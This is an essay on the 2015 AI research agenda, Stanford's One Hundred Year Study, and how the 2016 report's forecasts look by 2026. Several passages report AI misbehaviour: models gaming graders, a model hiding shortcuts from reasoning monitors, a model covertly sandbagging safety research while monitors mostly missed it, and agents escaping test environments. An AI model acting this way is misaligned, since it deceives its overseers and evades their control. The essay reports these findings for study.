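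*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* identified machines that rewrite themselves as the new difficulty for verification. Such a machine would need to check that its successor reasons reliably, but Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that a consistent system of logic strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. The machine therefore can't simply prove that a successor using the same logic is trustworthy. On validity, the paper expressed doubt that anyone could write down human values in full, since programming a machine to follow even a literal version of the law was far beyond what programmers could do. It suggested that machines might infer people's preferences from their behaviour, and warned that capable systems trained by reward would try to manipulate the reward. For security, it proposed "containers", closed environments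 for systems that might do damage elsewhere.

Control was the most serious topic. A machine pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot finish the task once it is off. It also has a reason to gather resources. Russell and colleagues wanted research on "corrigible" systems, which do not resist when people correct them or shut them down.

"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" treated an intelligence explosion as an open question. It quoted the AAAI panel's "overall skepticism" and request for a better definition of the term, as well as the questions about loss of control in Horvitz's founding memo for AI100. It also invited work that would "extend or critique" existing ideas. The paper kept the panel's call for research but did not repeat its reassurance of the public, and this omission was more consistent with how little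 anyone knew.

### How people who disagreed could sign

The agenda listed problems but included no estimate of the danger, so people could accept it without agreeing on how large the danger was. Someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand can accept the same list as someone who puts it at one in two.

Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) quotes Selman, who had contributed to both documents, as saying that superintelligence was "not that big of a worry for us". He thought it was a job for "a few people" and doubted that computers would become great programmers or mathematicians. In the same week, Musk said that some bad outcomes might leave human civilization unable to recover. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes LeCun, one of the best-known skeptics, as supporting precautions even if an AI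 uprising was "very unlikely and very far in the future". The post argues that "skeptics" and "believers" wanted nearly the same thing, which was for a few bright people to start work without panic or bans. But it also acknowledges serious differences over how quickly to act, which depended mostly on whether AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to respond.

Legal scholars call this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do and set aside their disagreement about why. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) recommends it for AI policy when the underlying dispute is hard to resolve and action is urgent. The main objections, according to the same paper, are that the agreement may break down as circumstances change, that it may cut short a debate that would have led to a better outcome, and that if it covers only vague principles, it can hide the dispute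 without producing any policy.

The last objection applies more to the letter than to the agenda. Almost everyone wants AI systems to do what "we" want, and the phrase leaves open who "we" are. The agenda and the grants were specific enough to produce work. But outsiders mistook the signatures for a verdict on the danger. Some journalists reported the letter as a call to protect humanity from machines, and a think tank accused the movement behind it of Luddism, a charge the Future of Life Institute rejected in *Think tank dismisses leading AI researchers as Luddites*.

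The 2015 agreement covered little beyond research, and the hidden dispute later became public. In 2023 the institute asked AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months, and in 2025 it called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be done safely. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, described a debate that had begun to turn tribal, with name-calling on both sides.

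### What became of the agenda by 2026

The question about jobs now has a partial answer. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 U.S. layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies blamed on AI. The bank saw AI weighing on marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry, so creative and office work was affected early. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and mass unemployment has not arrived. *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (HRD America, December 2026) put the national unemployment rate at 4.0%.

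Verification has gone much better for mathematics than for AI systems themselves. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published its models' proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about waves, along with a version that a computer can check line by line. Selman's doubt about great mathematicians has not held up. But nobody can prove that the models behind such results will behave well, or even consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy. The best five answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged only 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the questions.

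The warning about reward was the agenda's best prediction. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, July 2026) studied versions of an OpenAI model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often did what the grader wanted. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. As in the vacuum cleaner example, the penalty was for visible shortcuts, so the model learned to make them less visible.

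In 2015 Russell and colleagues wrote that researchers had done little work on how a machine's learned grasp of human concepts would carry over to new situations. Many researchers now study this, with mixed results. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) reports that after older models from the AI company Anthropic were trained to advise people on ethical dilemmas, their own misbehaviour on a quite different test fell to about zero. Yet Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

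*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* said that, from a cryptographic perspective, the contest between attack and defence appeared to favour defenders. That judgement looks less safe now. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reported that one of the company's models, working with a single researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. HAWK was not yet in use, so in this case the discovery helped defenders, but an attacker with the same model could have kept it secret.

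"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" recognized that containing AI in general might prove too difficult, and suggested designing each system and its container together. Containment has since become a practical problem. Anthropic and OpenAI have both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report (December 2026).

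The problem posed by Gödel's theorem has mattered less than its place in the agenda suggested. It would stop a developer who was trying to prove that a self-improving machine is safe, but developers cannot prove that any large model is safe, whether or not it improves itself. "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" envisioned machines with separate modules for prediction, goals and planning, which engineers could check one by one. It mentioned neural networks only once, in a sentence about verification, although deep learning was already transforming the field. Open Philanthropy noted that deep learning was also somewhat under-represented among the funded projects.

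Partly for this reason, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* omitted several problems with machines that talk. It did not list persuasion, but Hackenburg and colleagues (June 2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. It also did not mention emotional attachment to machines, although the AAAI panel had discussed machines that only appear to care. Futurism (October 2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, was sued over the deaths of underage users and later went bankrupt.

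The 2015 priorities also assumed that people would do the proposed research. AI models now do some of it, and not always honestly. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the work was presented as AI capabilities research, but only about 10% when it was presented as safety research. The model did not disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitors mostly failed to detect it.

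## How the One Hundred Year Study is built

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark wrote their agenda once, but Eric Horvitz designed AI100 in 2014 so that researchers would keep returning to the same subject until at least 2115.

### Why a century, and why Stanford

Horvitz argued that nobody can anticipate all the opportunities and problems AI will bring, "so we need to create an enduring process", as Campus Technology's *New Stanford AI Study To Last 100 Years* (2015) quotes him. He did not expect the first panel to see a hundred years ahead, and he thought people would reinvent the work every several years. The main benefit of the study's length is that later panels can check what earlier ones believed, so a panel in 2060 could see where the panels of 2016 and 2021 went wrong.

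Horvitz chose a university because he thought it would be the most stable host. Russ Altman, the Stanford bioengineer who became AI100's faculty director, said nobody knew what "artificial intelligence" would mean in 50 or 70 years, but told Campus Technology "it's a pretty good bet that Stanford will be around". Stanford also had strong departments of law, philosophy and medicine. It helped that Horvitz had studied there and knew its president, John Hennessy, as a fellow computer scientist. According to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford to host 100-year-long Artificial Intelligence study* (2015), he took the idea to Hennessy, who supported it. Stanford accepted the proposal in June 2014.

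GeekWire reported that Horvitz and his wife, Mary, paid for the study with an endowment, a gift that the university invests so that the returns can cover the costs each year. In his slides, Horvitz described the study as funded for as long as Stanford exists.

Because the study has an endowment, its panels don't need to ask governments or AI companies for money before each report. But Horvitz ran a Microsoft research laboratory, wrote the first list of topics, and sat on the committee that recruited the first authors, one of whom also worked at Microsoft. The endowment limits his influence over later panels, since he cannot threaten to stop paying, but he had already influenced the original design.

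### From charge to publication

The faculty director handles administration and oversees the programme. The Standing Committee, which had seven members at the start, writes the "charge", a set of instructions for the next report. It then recruits a Study Panel, which has about a year to carry out the charge. Afterwards the committee presents the findings to governments, companies and the public.

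The second cycle shows better how the study works, because the committee rushed the first. Some readers criticized the 2016 report because its authors came from too few countries and disciplines. Grosz and Stone accepted the criticism, blamed the short schedule, and reported that the committee had since added members from the social sciences and humanities.

In 2019 the committee commissioned two workshops to bring in a wider range of people. One, "Prediction in Practice", dealt with software that predicts what people will do, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. It met for two days at Cornell Tech in New York, and AI100 shared the cost with other funders. The other, "Coding Caring", looked at the use of AI in caring for people and the role of gender and working relationships in that care. According to AI100, the committee used the workshops' findings that summer to write the panel's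 charge and recruited Michael Littman of Brown University as chair. The panel's report came out in September 2021.

Grosz and Stone described the writing of the first report in the most detail. The committee considered a general survey of AI, or a close study of one technology or industry, but chose city life because many kinds of AI would come together there. It limited the study to North America because the panel did not have time to cover the variety of cities elsewhere properly. The panel held online brainstorming sessions, then drafted its sections in one day at AAAI's conference in February 2016. It revised the drafts over the following months and met again in July to pick the main messages, which appear in the margins of the published text.

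The Standing Committee can also call special studies between reports. Horvitz promised a public archive that would include "deliberations" as well as finished reports. Stanford's digital repository holds the first report (Stone 2016, *AI100 Study Panel Report 2016*). Records of the deliberations would be more valuable to an outsider, because they could show who disagreed and why. Nobody can find that out about the AAAI panel. Keeping such records would also make members more careful about what they said.

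### Eighteen topics

Horvitz's founding memo lists eighteen sample topics that panels might study. Three concern the technology and its uptake: technical trends and surprises, key opportunities, and delays in putting AI to use. Seven concern society: privacy, democracy and freedom, law, ethics, economics, warfare, and criminal uses. Horvitz also listed collaboration between people and machines, human cognition, the psychology of people who deal with smart machines, and communication with the public. Safety and autonomy is one topic, and loss of control is another. The last two are neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, including whether a machine could be conscious.

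Horvitz asked, for example, whether a system that sounds human on the telephone should have to disclose that it is a machine. He imagined malware that follows a person across several devices, runs experiments to improve its skills, and then steals money. Under the democracy heading he asked about systems trained to secretly change how people vote, and under psychology about the relationships and dependencies people might form with software. The 2015 research agenda left out persuasion and emotional attachment, although Horvitz had written about them a year earlier.

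A list of topics does not commit anyone to study them. Warfare was on it, but the 2016 report left it out.

### Loss of control and the cost of delay

Horvitz asked whether a loss of control over AI is possible, how it might come about, and what research would make it less likely. These are good questions, and more open than the AAAI subgroup's advice to explain to the public why scientists felt comfortable. But he presented answering them largely as a way to relieve worry. He wanted people's anxieties addressed "even if they are unwarranted", and said studies could reduce them by showing that the feared outcomes are infeasible or by giving guidance on how to make them less likely. He did not mention that a study might find a serious danger and no good remedy, in which case people should worry more.

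Horvitz treated fear as a problem in itself under two other topics, psychology and communication. Under psychology, he asked what fears of superintelligence are based on and how popular media contribute to them. Under communication, he asked whether anxiety about loss of control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or stop research that would help humanity. The more technical questions about control are under safety and autonomy. One is whether a system could recognize that it does not know enough to act, and then ask a person for help.

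Horvitz also predicted that delays and missed opportunities in using AI would "likely continue to outweigh" the concerns people had raised. He reasoned that working prototypes already existed in medicine, education and transport, and that people were dying because hospitals and others had not adopted them. Barbara Grosz's 2015 slides on Horvitz's study gave the examples of predicting infections in hospitals and alerting distracted drivers.

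For the ordinary harms of AI in 2014, this was plausible. For catastrophes, it depends on numbers that Horvitz did not give. Suppose that delay leads to 100,000 deaths a year and that the worst catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people. Delay is then the larger expected loss only if the yearly chance of that catastrophe is below 100,000 / 8,000,000,000, or 1 in 80,000, and few people could claim to know that it is. Society does not always have to choose between avoiding delay and avoiding catastrophe, since a hospital can start using AI to predict infections without making it any more likely that people will lose control of AI.

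Ten years later, the emphasis was different. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) recommended ten priorities, the last of which was the study of catastrophic outcomes, including pathogens designed with AI and "irrevocable losses of human control over AI systems". It called for laws to keep powerful systems out of use unless they meet standards of due diligence. It did not discuss unwarranted anxieties or weigh these dangers against the harm that delay could cause. Because four people signed the statement, it does not show how far Horvitz's own views had moved, but all four had led or founded AI100.

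### The same people

Many of AI100's people came from the AAAI panel. Grosz chaired the founding Standing Committee, which also included Horvitz and Tom Mitchell. Five of the 17 people who wrote the 2016 report had been AAAI panelists: Peter Stone, Oren Etzioni, Sarit Kraus, David Parkes and Milind Tambe. Craig Boutilier, another panelist, helped write the 2021 report. Stone later chaired the Standing Committee, followed by Vincent Conitzer, who was not on the panel. According to AI100, the current chair is Sheila McIlraith, who was also an AAAI panelist.

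This continuity has practical advantages. People who remember why an earlier group chose its wording can explain it to the next group, and well-known researchers can more easily recruit others and get people to listen. Grosz and Stone recall that Finland's prime minister invited Stone to speak at the 2017 announcement of the country's AI strategy.

The disadvantage is that agreement between reports is weaker evidence. The 2016 panel saw "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", in a passage that Horvitz reproduced in his slides. The AAAI panel had also been skeptical seven years earlier, but nearly a third of the 2016 authors had sat on that panel, so the two findings were not fully independent.

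By 2021 the membership had changed almost completely. Julie Shah of MIT was the only author of the 2016 report also listed as an author in 2021. But the turnover did not solve the problem of shared assumptions. Stanford HAI's *AI Goes Mainstream* (2026), which announced a talk on the third report, said the talk would address why the field's insiders had underestimated how far scaling would go. Scaling here means training the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, with ever more data and computing power. If a nearly new group underestimated it too, the assumptions probably came from the field as a whole, and the Standing Committee would have to look further outside the field for people who don't share them.

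### The AI Index and the five-year gap

After the first report, AI100 started a yearly companion, the AI Index, which collects data on research, technical progress and AI's effects on society. Yoav Shoham, a member of the founding Standing Committee, was its first director, and the first edition appeared in December 2017. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) described the Index as "conceived within" AI100 but independent. Both projects now belong to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI.

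Five years between reports is a long time in this field. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after the second AI100 report and four years before the third. A release of this kind is an obvious occasion for a special study. The 2024 list of priorities appeared in the meantime, but it was a few pages of advice from four people, not the work of a panel.

A long gap between reports also hides the shape of a trend. AI100 credits Horvitz with the remark that it takes at least two points to define a line, which was one reason for asking the same questions in each report. But two points are not enough to tell a line from a curve. Suppose some measure of ability is 1 in 2021 and 32 in 2026. It will reach 63 in 2031 if it grows by the same amount each year, but 1,024 if it doubles each year. Yearly figures would show which pattern has held so far, because the 2022 figure would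 be about 7 with steady growth and 2 with doubling.

Yearly data can also catch reversals that a panel looking only once every five years would miss. In the technical performance chapter of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition, Stanford HAI reported that American and Chinese models had traded first place several times since early 2025, and that the best American model led by 2.7% in March 2026.

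People still have to interpret the numbers. The same chapter cites a review that found 42% of the questions in GSM8K, a popular test of school mathematics, to be invalid. Models may also score highly on a public leaderboard partly because they were adapted to it. Nobody has yearly figures for the chance of losing control of AI, so a panel has to rely on judgement there. The index also has ties to the industry. Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as the index's co-chair from 2019 to 2024.

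### What comparison over time needs

Readers can compare reports fairly only if each one answers the same questions. AI100 has had standing questions only since 2021, so the first full comparison is between the 2021 and 2026 reports. Horvitz also expected people to keep reinventing the study, which could make its reports harder to compare. The 2026 panel sensibly made room for both consistency and change by answering the twelve standing questions and adding two "deep dives" on other subjects.

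Readers also need someone to assess the earlier claims. Horvitz's first topic included how well people had predicted advances in AI, and AI100 has started to answer that question. The second panel's charge was to reflect on the first report and indicate what had changed, which the panel did in a set of annotations. The third panel continued the practice with its comparison with 2021. This is less strict than hindsight scoring, because someone who already knows the outcome can read a vague prediction generously or harshly.

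The weakest part of the design is how little the panels overlap. Only one member returned in 2021, so changes in the answers may simply reflect the change in membership. Keeping more of the old members would help, but it would also preserve their assumptions. The Standing Committee could avoid this trade-off by asking the previous panel to answer the questions again, separately from the new one. Suppose the 2021 panel had rated a danger 2 out of 10 and the 2026 panel rated it 5. If the 2021 panel now rated it 4, two points of the rise would reflect what its members had learned since, and the remaining point would reflect the change of panel.

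## An expert forecast: the 2016 report on life in 2030

AI100's first panel had about a year to work and no earlier report to compare with its own. Peter Stone of the University of Texas at Austin chaired the 17-member panel, which published *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* on 1 September 2016. Thirteen members worked at universities, three at companies and one at a nonprofit institute. Most were AI researchers, such as Rodney Brooks, who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner, but the panel also included the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the law professor Ryan Calo. All but two members worked in North America. None of the three people who wrote the 2015 research agenda was on the panel.

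### A typical North American city

According to Grosz and Stone, the Standing Committee asked the panel to identify the advances that AI might make over fifteen years and their effects on daily life in cities. The panel was also to identify the scientific, legal and policy work needed to bring those advances about. In asking for this, the committee assumed that the advances were worth having. The panel's other two tasks were to identify steps that would steer the advances towards the good of society and the ethical and design problems they would raise.

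Focusing on a city, where many kinds of AI operate alongside each other, helped the panel in places to notice effects it would probably have missed by studying only cars or only taxes. For example, the panel noticed that many local governments depend on income from speeding and parking tickets, which they would lose if self-driving cars obeyed the law and drove off to park somewhere cheap.

The choice also excluded military applications, although the committee said it did not mean to play down the importance of watching them. Markoff (2016) reported in *How Tech Giants Are Devising Real Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* that the panel also considered the subject outside its expertise. A blog summary, *Artificial Intelligence and life in 2030* (2016), pointed out that the focus on city life also neglected manufacturing, agriculture, retail and finance. The panel did not give a chapter to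 scientific research or programming, the work machines would have to do for an intelligence explosion to begin.

### Fifteen years back and fifteen years forward

The panel relied on its members' judgement to review the past and forecast the future in eight domains of city life. In the chapter on home robots, for example, it looked back to the first Roomba, which in 2002 had 512 bytes of working memory and did nothing more intelligent than avoid falling down stairs. By 2016 there were sixteen million Roombas, and newer robot vacuum cleaners could build a map of the house. But hardly any other home robot had succeeded, because homes are full of steps and reliable hardware is expensive. The panel expected cheaper sensors, faster chips and shared data to help, and thought that research on robot arms might reach the home "perhaps around 2025". Even so, it expected commercial robots to stay limited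 to narrow jobs.

| Domain | Changes the panel saw by 2016 | What it expected by 2030 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | Google's self-driving cars had covered 1.5 million miles | Self-driving cars are common, and fewer people own a car | Safe, reliable hardware |
| Home and service robots | Robot vacuum cleaners, and little else | Special-purpose robots deliver packages and clean offices | Cost and reliability of hardware |
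| Healthcare | Surgical robots and electronic records | Software helps doctors with diagnosis, but radiology is not fully automated | Regulation, poor software design and lack of trust |
| Education | Online courses with tens of thousands of students | Tutoring software assists teachers without replacing them | Lack of money and of evidence that it works |
| Low-resource communities | Early projects, such as predicting which children risk lead poisoning | More such projects, if funders support them | Little commercial reward, and lack of trust |
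| Public safety and security | Fraud detection, cameras and crime prediction | Cities rely heavily on all three, and on drones | Public trust and biased data |
| Employment and workplace | Digital technology had mostly affected mid-skilled workers, such as travel agents | AI replaces tasks more often than whole jobs | People's fear of being pushed aside |
| Entertainment | Social networks and automatic recommendations | Entertainment is more interactive and personal | Less contact between people |

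The panel gave no probabilities and few dates apart from 2030 itself. It called developments "likely" or "unlikely", or wrote that they would "soon be commonplace". If 12 out of 20 "likely" developments happen, readers cannot tell whether the panel meant 60% and judged well or meant 90% and was badly overconfident. Many projections also came with conditions. AI could improve the health of millions of people, but only if doctors, nurses and patients trusted it and if policy, regulatory and commercial obstacles disappeared, so the panel can point to those obstacles if people's health does not improve.

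The panel stated its conditions honestly, though, and its account of the obstacles is the strongest part of the report. It explained why software had not transformed medical imaging, despite having become very good at recognising what is in ordinary photographs. A hospital needs a program that can judge whether a slightly darker smudge in the liver might be cancer, not just one that can tell a liver from a kidney. Strict rules govern such judgements, privacy law makes it hard to pool scans from different hospitals, and a radiologist would probably still have to look at every image, so the hospital would save little.

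In every domain, the panel assumed that AI would advance gradually, "not in sudden, unexpected jumps in the techniques themselves", although it allowed that small improvements could occasionally lead to game-changing applications. The panel's own review of the past gave reasons to doubt this assumption. No team finished the 2004 desert race for driverless cars, and few people then predicted that major companies would have such cars on the road by 2015. The rapid spread of online courses also surprised the panel, and it called the growth of health apps "unanticipated". These surprises were mostly about how people used technology, which the assumption permits. But the leap in image recognition after 2012 came from a technique that many researchers had given up on.

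### AI in 2016 and what governments should do

According to the panel, AI in 2016 consisted of specialised tools, not a general-purpose system, and each application took years of research and careful construction. In UT Austin's *Q&A with Peter Stone*, published with the report, Stone warned against assuming that a machine that can drive a car can also fold laundry, since the two tasks need very different algorithms.

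Deep learning had changed computer vision more than any other field, and machines outperformed people at some narrow image-classification tasks. It was also making progress in speech and language. It had revived reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and the combination had produced AlphaGo, which beat a human champion at the board game Go. The panel credited large data sets, cloud computing and better hardware for much of this progress. Older methods based on logic, planning and probability were becoming less prominent. The panel expected some of them to return as people discovered the "inevitable limitations" of systems that learn a whole task with deep learning alone.

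The 2016 report made three recommendations. The first was that every level of government should acquire technical expertise in AI, because officials without it may block a useful system or approve a dangerous one on a company's word. The second was to remove obstacles to research on the fairness, security, privacy and social effects of AI. American laws on computer fraud and copyright left it unclear whether outsiders could legally take a company's system apart to examine it. The third was to increase public and private funding for interdisciplinary studies of AI's social effects.

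The panel also agreed that attempts to regulate "AI" in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition and the risks differ from one domain to another. It thought each industry needed its own rules. It preferred broad legal duties, tough transparency requirements and real enforcement to detailed instructions, citing a comparison of privacy law in five countries. Strict, detailed rules in Spain and France had led companies to concentrate on avoiding fines, while vaguer goals in Germany and the United States, backed by enforcement, had led them to hire privacy staff and take responsibility. Deirdre Mulligan, who co-wrote the comparison, sat on the Standing Committee.

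The case for separate rules was good as long as each application was engineered separately. In 2016, a hospital's diagnostic program and a city's traffic software had little in common that a single regulator could have inspected. The case is much weaker when the same model answers medical questions, tutors children and writes software, because a fault in that model can affect all three uses at once.

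### The statement on risk

The panel wrote in the executive summary that it had found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Its reason was that nobody had developed machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. A few pages later, it added that AI systems were unlikely to choose to harm people in the near term, but that people could use them to do harm.

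The statement was limited to imminent threats, and in 2016 there was good reason to believe it. By the panel's own description, each system could do one narrow thing, after years of work by specialists. Such systems were not about to threaten humanity, whatever their goals were. But the panel relied on a weaker reason, that machines had no lasting goals of their own. A machine without such goals can still be part of a catastrophe if a person gives it one. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had also argued the year before that a machine pursuing almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

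In the overview, the panel went much further. It contrasted real AI with the machines in movies and saw "no race of superhuman robots on the horizon or probably even possible." The phrase "or probably even possible" extends the claim from timing to what can ever exist. That fits badly with the panel's own definition of intelligence, which placed calculators and human brains on one spectrum, differing in scale, speed, autonomy and generality but not in kind. If that definition is right, it is hard to see why the spectrum should end at the human brain.

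Stuart Russell criticized the sentence in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, writing that the panel "provides no arguments or evidence whatever" (quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, 2020). He compared the panel to a group of leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure. He suspected a tribal instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks, and found it odd to defend a field by predicting that it would fail. Russell took the panel to mean that any AI at or above human level is impossible. A "race" of robots from the movies could mean something narrower, but he was right that the panel did not argue for the claim in either sense.

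Nine years after the panel began work, Stone (2025) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that he still stood by the passage. However, his quotation ends the sentence at "on the horizon", omitting the four disputed words without an ellipsis. The four words remain in AI100's *Overview*, the online version of the text.

### How the press reported it

UT Austin's press release, *Experts Forecast the Changes Artificial Intelligence Could Bring by 2030*, presented a 28,000-word study of transport, health, jobs and other everyday matters, and did not mention a threat to humankind. Journalists were more interested in the threat. Will Knight began his MIT Technology Review article, *Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, by reporting that the panel had concluded the odds of AI enslaving or eliminating humankind "within the next decade or so" were slim. The panel had given no odds,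 and it had not defined "imminent" as a decade. A later Digital Trends headline, *Stanford study concludes next generation of robots won't try to kill us*, turned a statement about existing research into a prediction about future machines. The article took the panel's key sentence second-hand from Fast Company magazine, with the wording slightly changed.

These reports kept some sense of a time limit. They omitted that the panel had expressed no such confidence about people who misuse AI, although Digital Trends did quote Stone as saying that people can use any technology "in evil ways". Coverage of the advice on regulation was less accurate. Markoff wrote in The New York Times that the panel thought it would be "impossible" to regulate AI, then quoted it as calling general regulation "misguided", which is a different claim. The panel had expected various industries to need their own rules,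 and Stone said in the same story, "We're not saying that there should be no regulation." The distinction was important because the story was mainly about five large technology companies that wanted to police themselves before governments stepped in, and Eric Horvitz, who had funded AI100, was taking part in their talks.

Knight also asked other researchers for their opinions. Ronald Arkin, who studies autonomous weapons at Georgia Tech, welcomed a change from "the so-called experts of doom". Max Tegmark agreed with the panel about AI's opportunities but thought it might have dismissed the risk from unforeseen technological shifts too hastily. Russell accepted that there was no imminent threat but objected that, by dismissing people with long-term concerns, the panel had implied that there was no long-term risk either.

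### What the frame settled in advance

Russell's objection applies to the study's design as well as its wording. If AI had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a national disaster by 2030, an accurate portrait of a typical city in that year would still leave the disaster out, because it would not happen in 49 futures out of 50. The portrait would look the same if the chance were one in a million. Dividing the study into domains had a similar effect, because a failure that hit hospitals, traffic and police on the same day would not belong in any one chapter. The study also did not cover the dangers of war or dangers that might arise after 2030.

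Each of these limits was reasonable for a first report written in a hurry, but together they meant that the panel had not studied catastrophic risk. None of the report's eight chapters examines how people might lose control of AI. The committee acknowledged the gap on military uses, but the panel dismissed superintelligence without investigating it. Stone told The New York Times that leaving out the "singularity" was "a conscious decision not to give credence to this".

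The panel argued that focusing on concrete domains kept it from speculating. Grosz and Stone wanted a "balanced and sober assessment" from people closely involved in the technology. The public already had plenty to read about robot uprisings, but very little about why hospital software disappoints doctors. Concrete claims are also easier to check, and in the preface the Standing Committee hoped that the report's failed predictions would be useful as well as its successful ones. Oren Etzioni, a panel member who polled other AI researchers about superintelligence that same month, told Knight that "the fearmongering is not based on any data".

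This is a good defence of the chapters on cars and hospitals, but it does not support the reassurance, because nobody had data showing that advanced machines would be safe either. The panel was also willing to speculate about the economy. It thought that most citizens might one day be unable to earn an acceptable living from their work, discussed a guaranteed basic income, and suggested that our artificially intelligent "children" might support us as grown children support their ageing parents. The panel had no data on that future and did not expect it by 2030, but wrote that it was "not too soon" for society to start discussing it.

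## Scoring the 2016 predictions about 2030

The first AI100 panel's forecast runs to the end of 2030, so a score from December 2026 is interim. Claims that look right or wrong now could still turn out otherwise in the remaining four years.

### Rules

A sentence counts as a prediction if it meets four conditions. It must describe life in a North American city in 2030 or earlier. The panel must make the claim itself, which excludes its mention of someone else's forecast that self-driving cars would be widely adopted by 2020. The sentence must use wording that commits the panel, such as "will", "likely" or "poised to". And the claim must not already have been true in 2016, which excludes the expectation that banks would use AI against fraud.

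The condition about wording excludes many claims. For example, the panel suggested that companies may shrink towards a natural size, perhaps one at which the chief executive can know everyone. *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (Lorica, 2026), an interview with Neil Thompson, the director of MIT's FutureTech group, advertised "Why Big Firms Win" as one of its topics. That suggests the opposite, but the panel only said "may", so its claim can't be marked wrong. The chapter on low-resource communities contains no firm predictions, so the two claims scored from it are the closest available.

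Eight of the eighteen claims below come from the main messages in the report's margins, and the others fill out the eight domains.

Many claims came with conditions, such as winning the trust of doctors. The marks ignore these conditions and depend only on the outcome, because otherwise a conditional claim could never fail. A thing counts as common if an ordinary resident of most large North American cities could use it without special effort. There are five marks:

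- **Already true:** it had happened by December 2026.
- **On course:** it will be true at the end of 2030 if recent trends continue. A claim that something will not happen can earn nothing better before then.
- **Off course:** it will be false if recent trends continue, but a plausible change could still rescue it.
- **Wrong:** its date has passed, or only a reversal of which there is no sign could make it true.
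- **Too vague to mark:** two reasonable people who agreed on all the facts could still disagree about whether it came true.

Some of the figures below date from 2024 or 2025. The marks that rest on them are provisional.

### The 2021 annotations

AI100 made its own first check after five years, when the 2021 panel commented on the 2016 report. Julie Shah, who had served on both panels, led the work. Each comment is attached to a phrase on a particular page. AI100 printed the comments at the back of the 2021 report, and online they appear when a reader hovers over the phrase, often with a link to the panel's fuller answer. A switch at the top of AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) turns the comments off. This is a good way to correct a forecast because the original wording stays in place and readers can see what the later panel is commenting on.

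The annotators conceded most about self-driving cars, calling the borrowed forecast of wide adoption by 2020 "overly optimistic, in retrospect". The 2016 panel had also thought that the cars might arrive suddenly enough to surprise the public. The annotators now expected a slow change, more like the switch to flat-screen televisions than the switch to smartphones. As evidence, they described a trial of a self-driving shuttle in one American city. Its human attendants often had to take over, especially for left turns in traffic, and drizzle could stop the shuttle from sensing its surroundings.

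They confirmed other parts of the report. Driver assistance had spread gradually, as the 2016 panel expected. Blind-spot warning systems were available in 30% of new cars in 2016 and 90% in 2021. The use of AI in healthcare had sped up. Reliable hardware was still hard to build, and the panel's three policy recommendations "remain great suggestions".

Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021), in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*, thought the 2016 panel had worried about the wrong thing on some subjects. The panel feared that social networks would replace meeting in person, but by 2021 most of the attention was on misinformation and "filter bubbles", in which people see only what they already agree with. The panel had also asked whether society would prevent the emergence of media conglomerates that control which ideas reach each person. The annotators replied, "Arguably, they emerged." Overall, they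 wrote, many of the harms were "no longer hypothetical".

The 2021 panel chose which phrases to annotate and did not score the predictions. It did not comment on flying vehicles, the statement that AI was no imminent threat to humankind, or the assumption that AI techniques would advance without sudden jumps, which underlies every forecast in the 2016 report.

Some annotations contain their own predictions. According to one, the pendulum "may be starting to swing back" from deep learning towards systems that people design more explicitly. Fourteen months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field moved further towards deep learning.

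### Cars and robots

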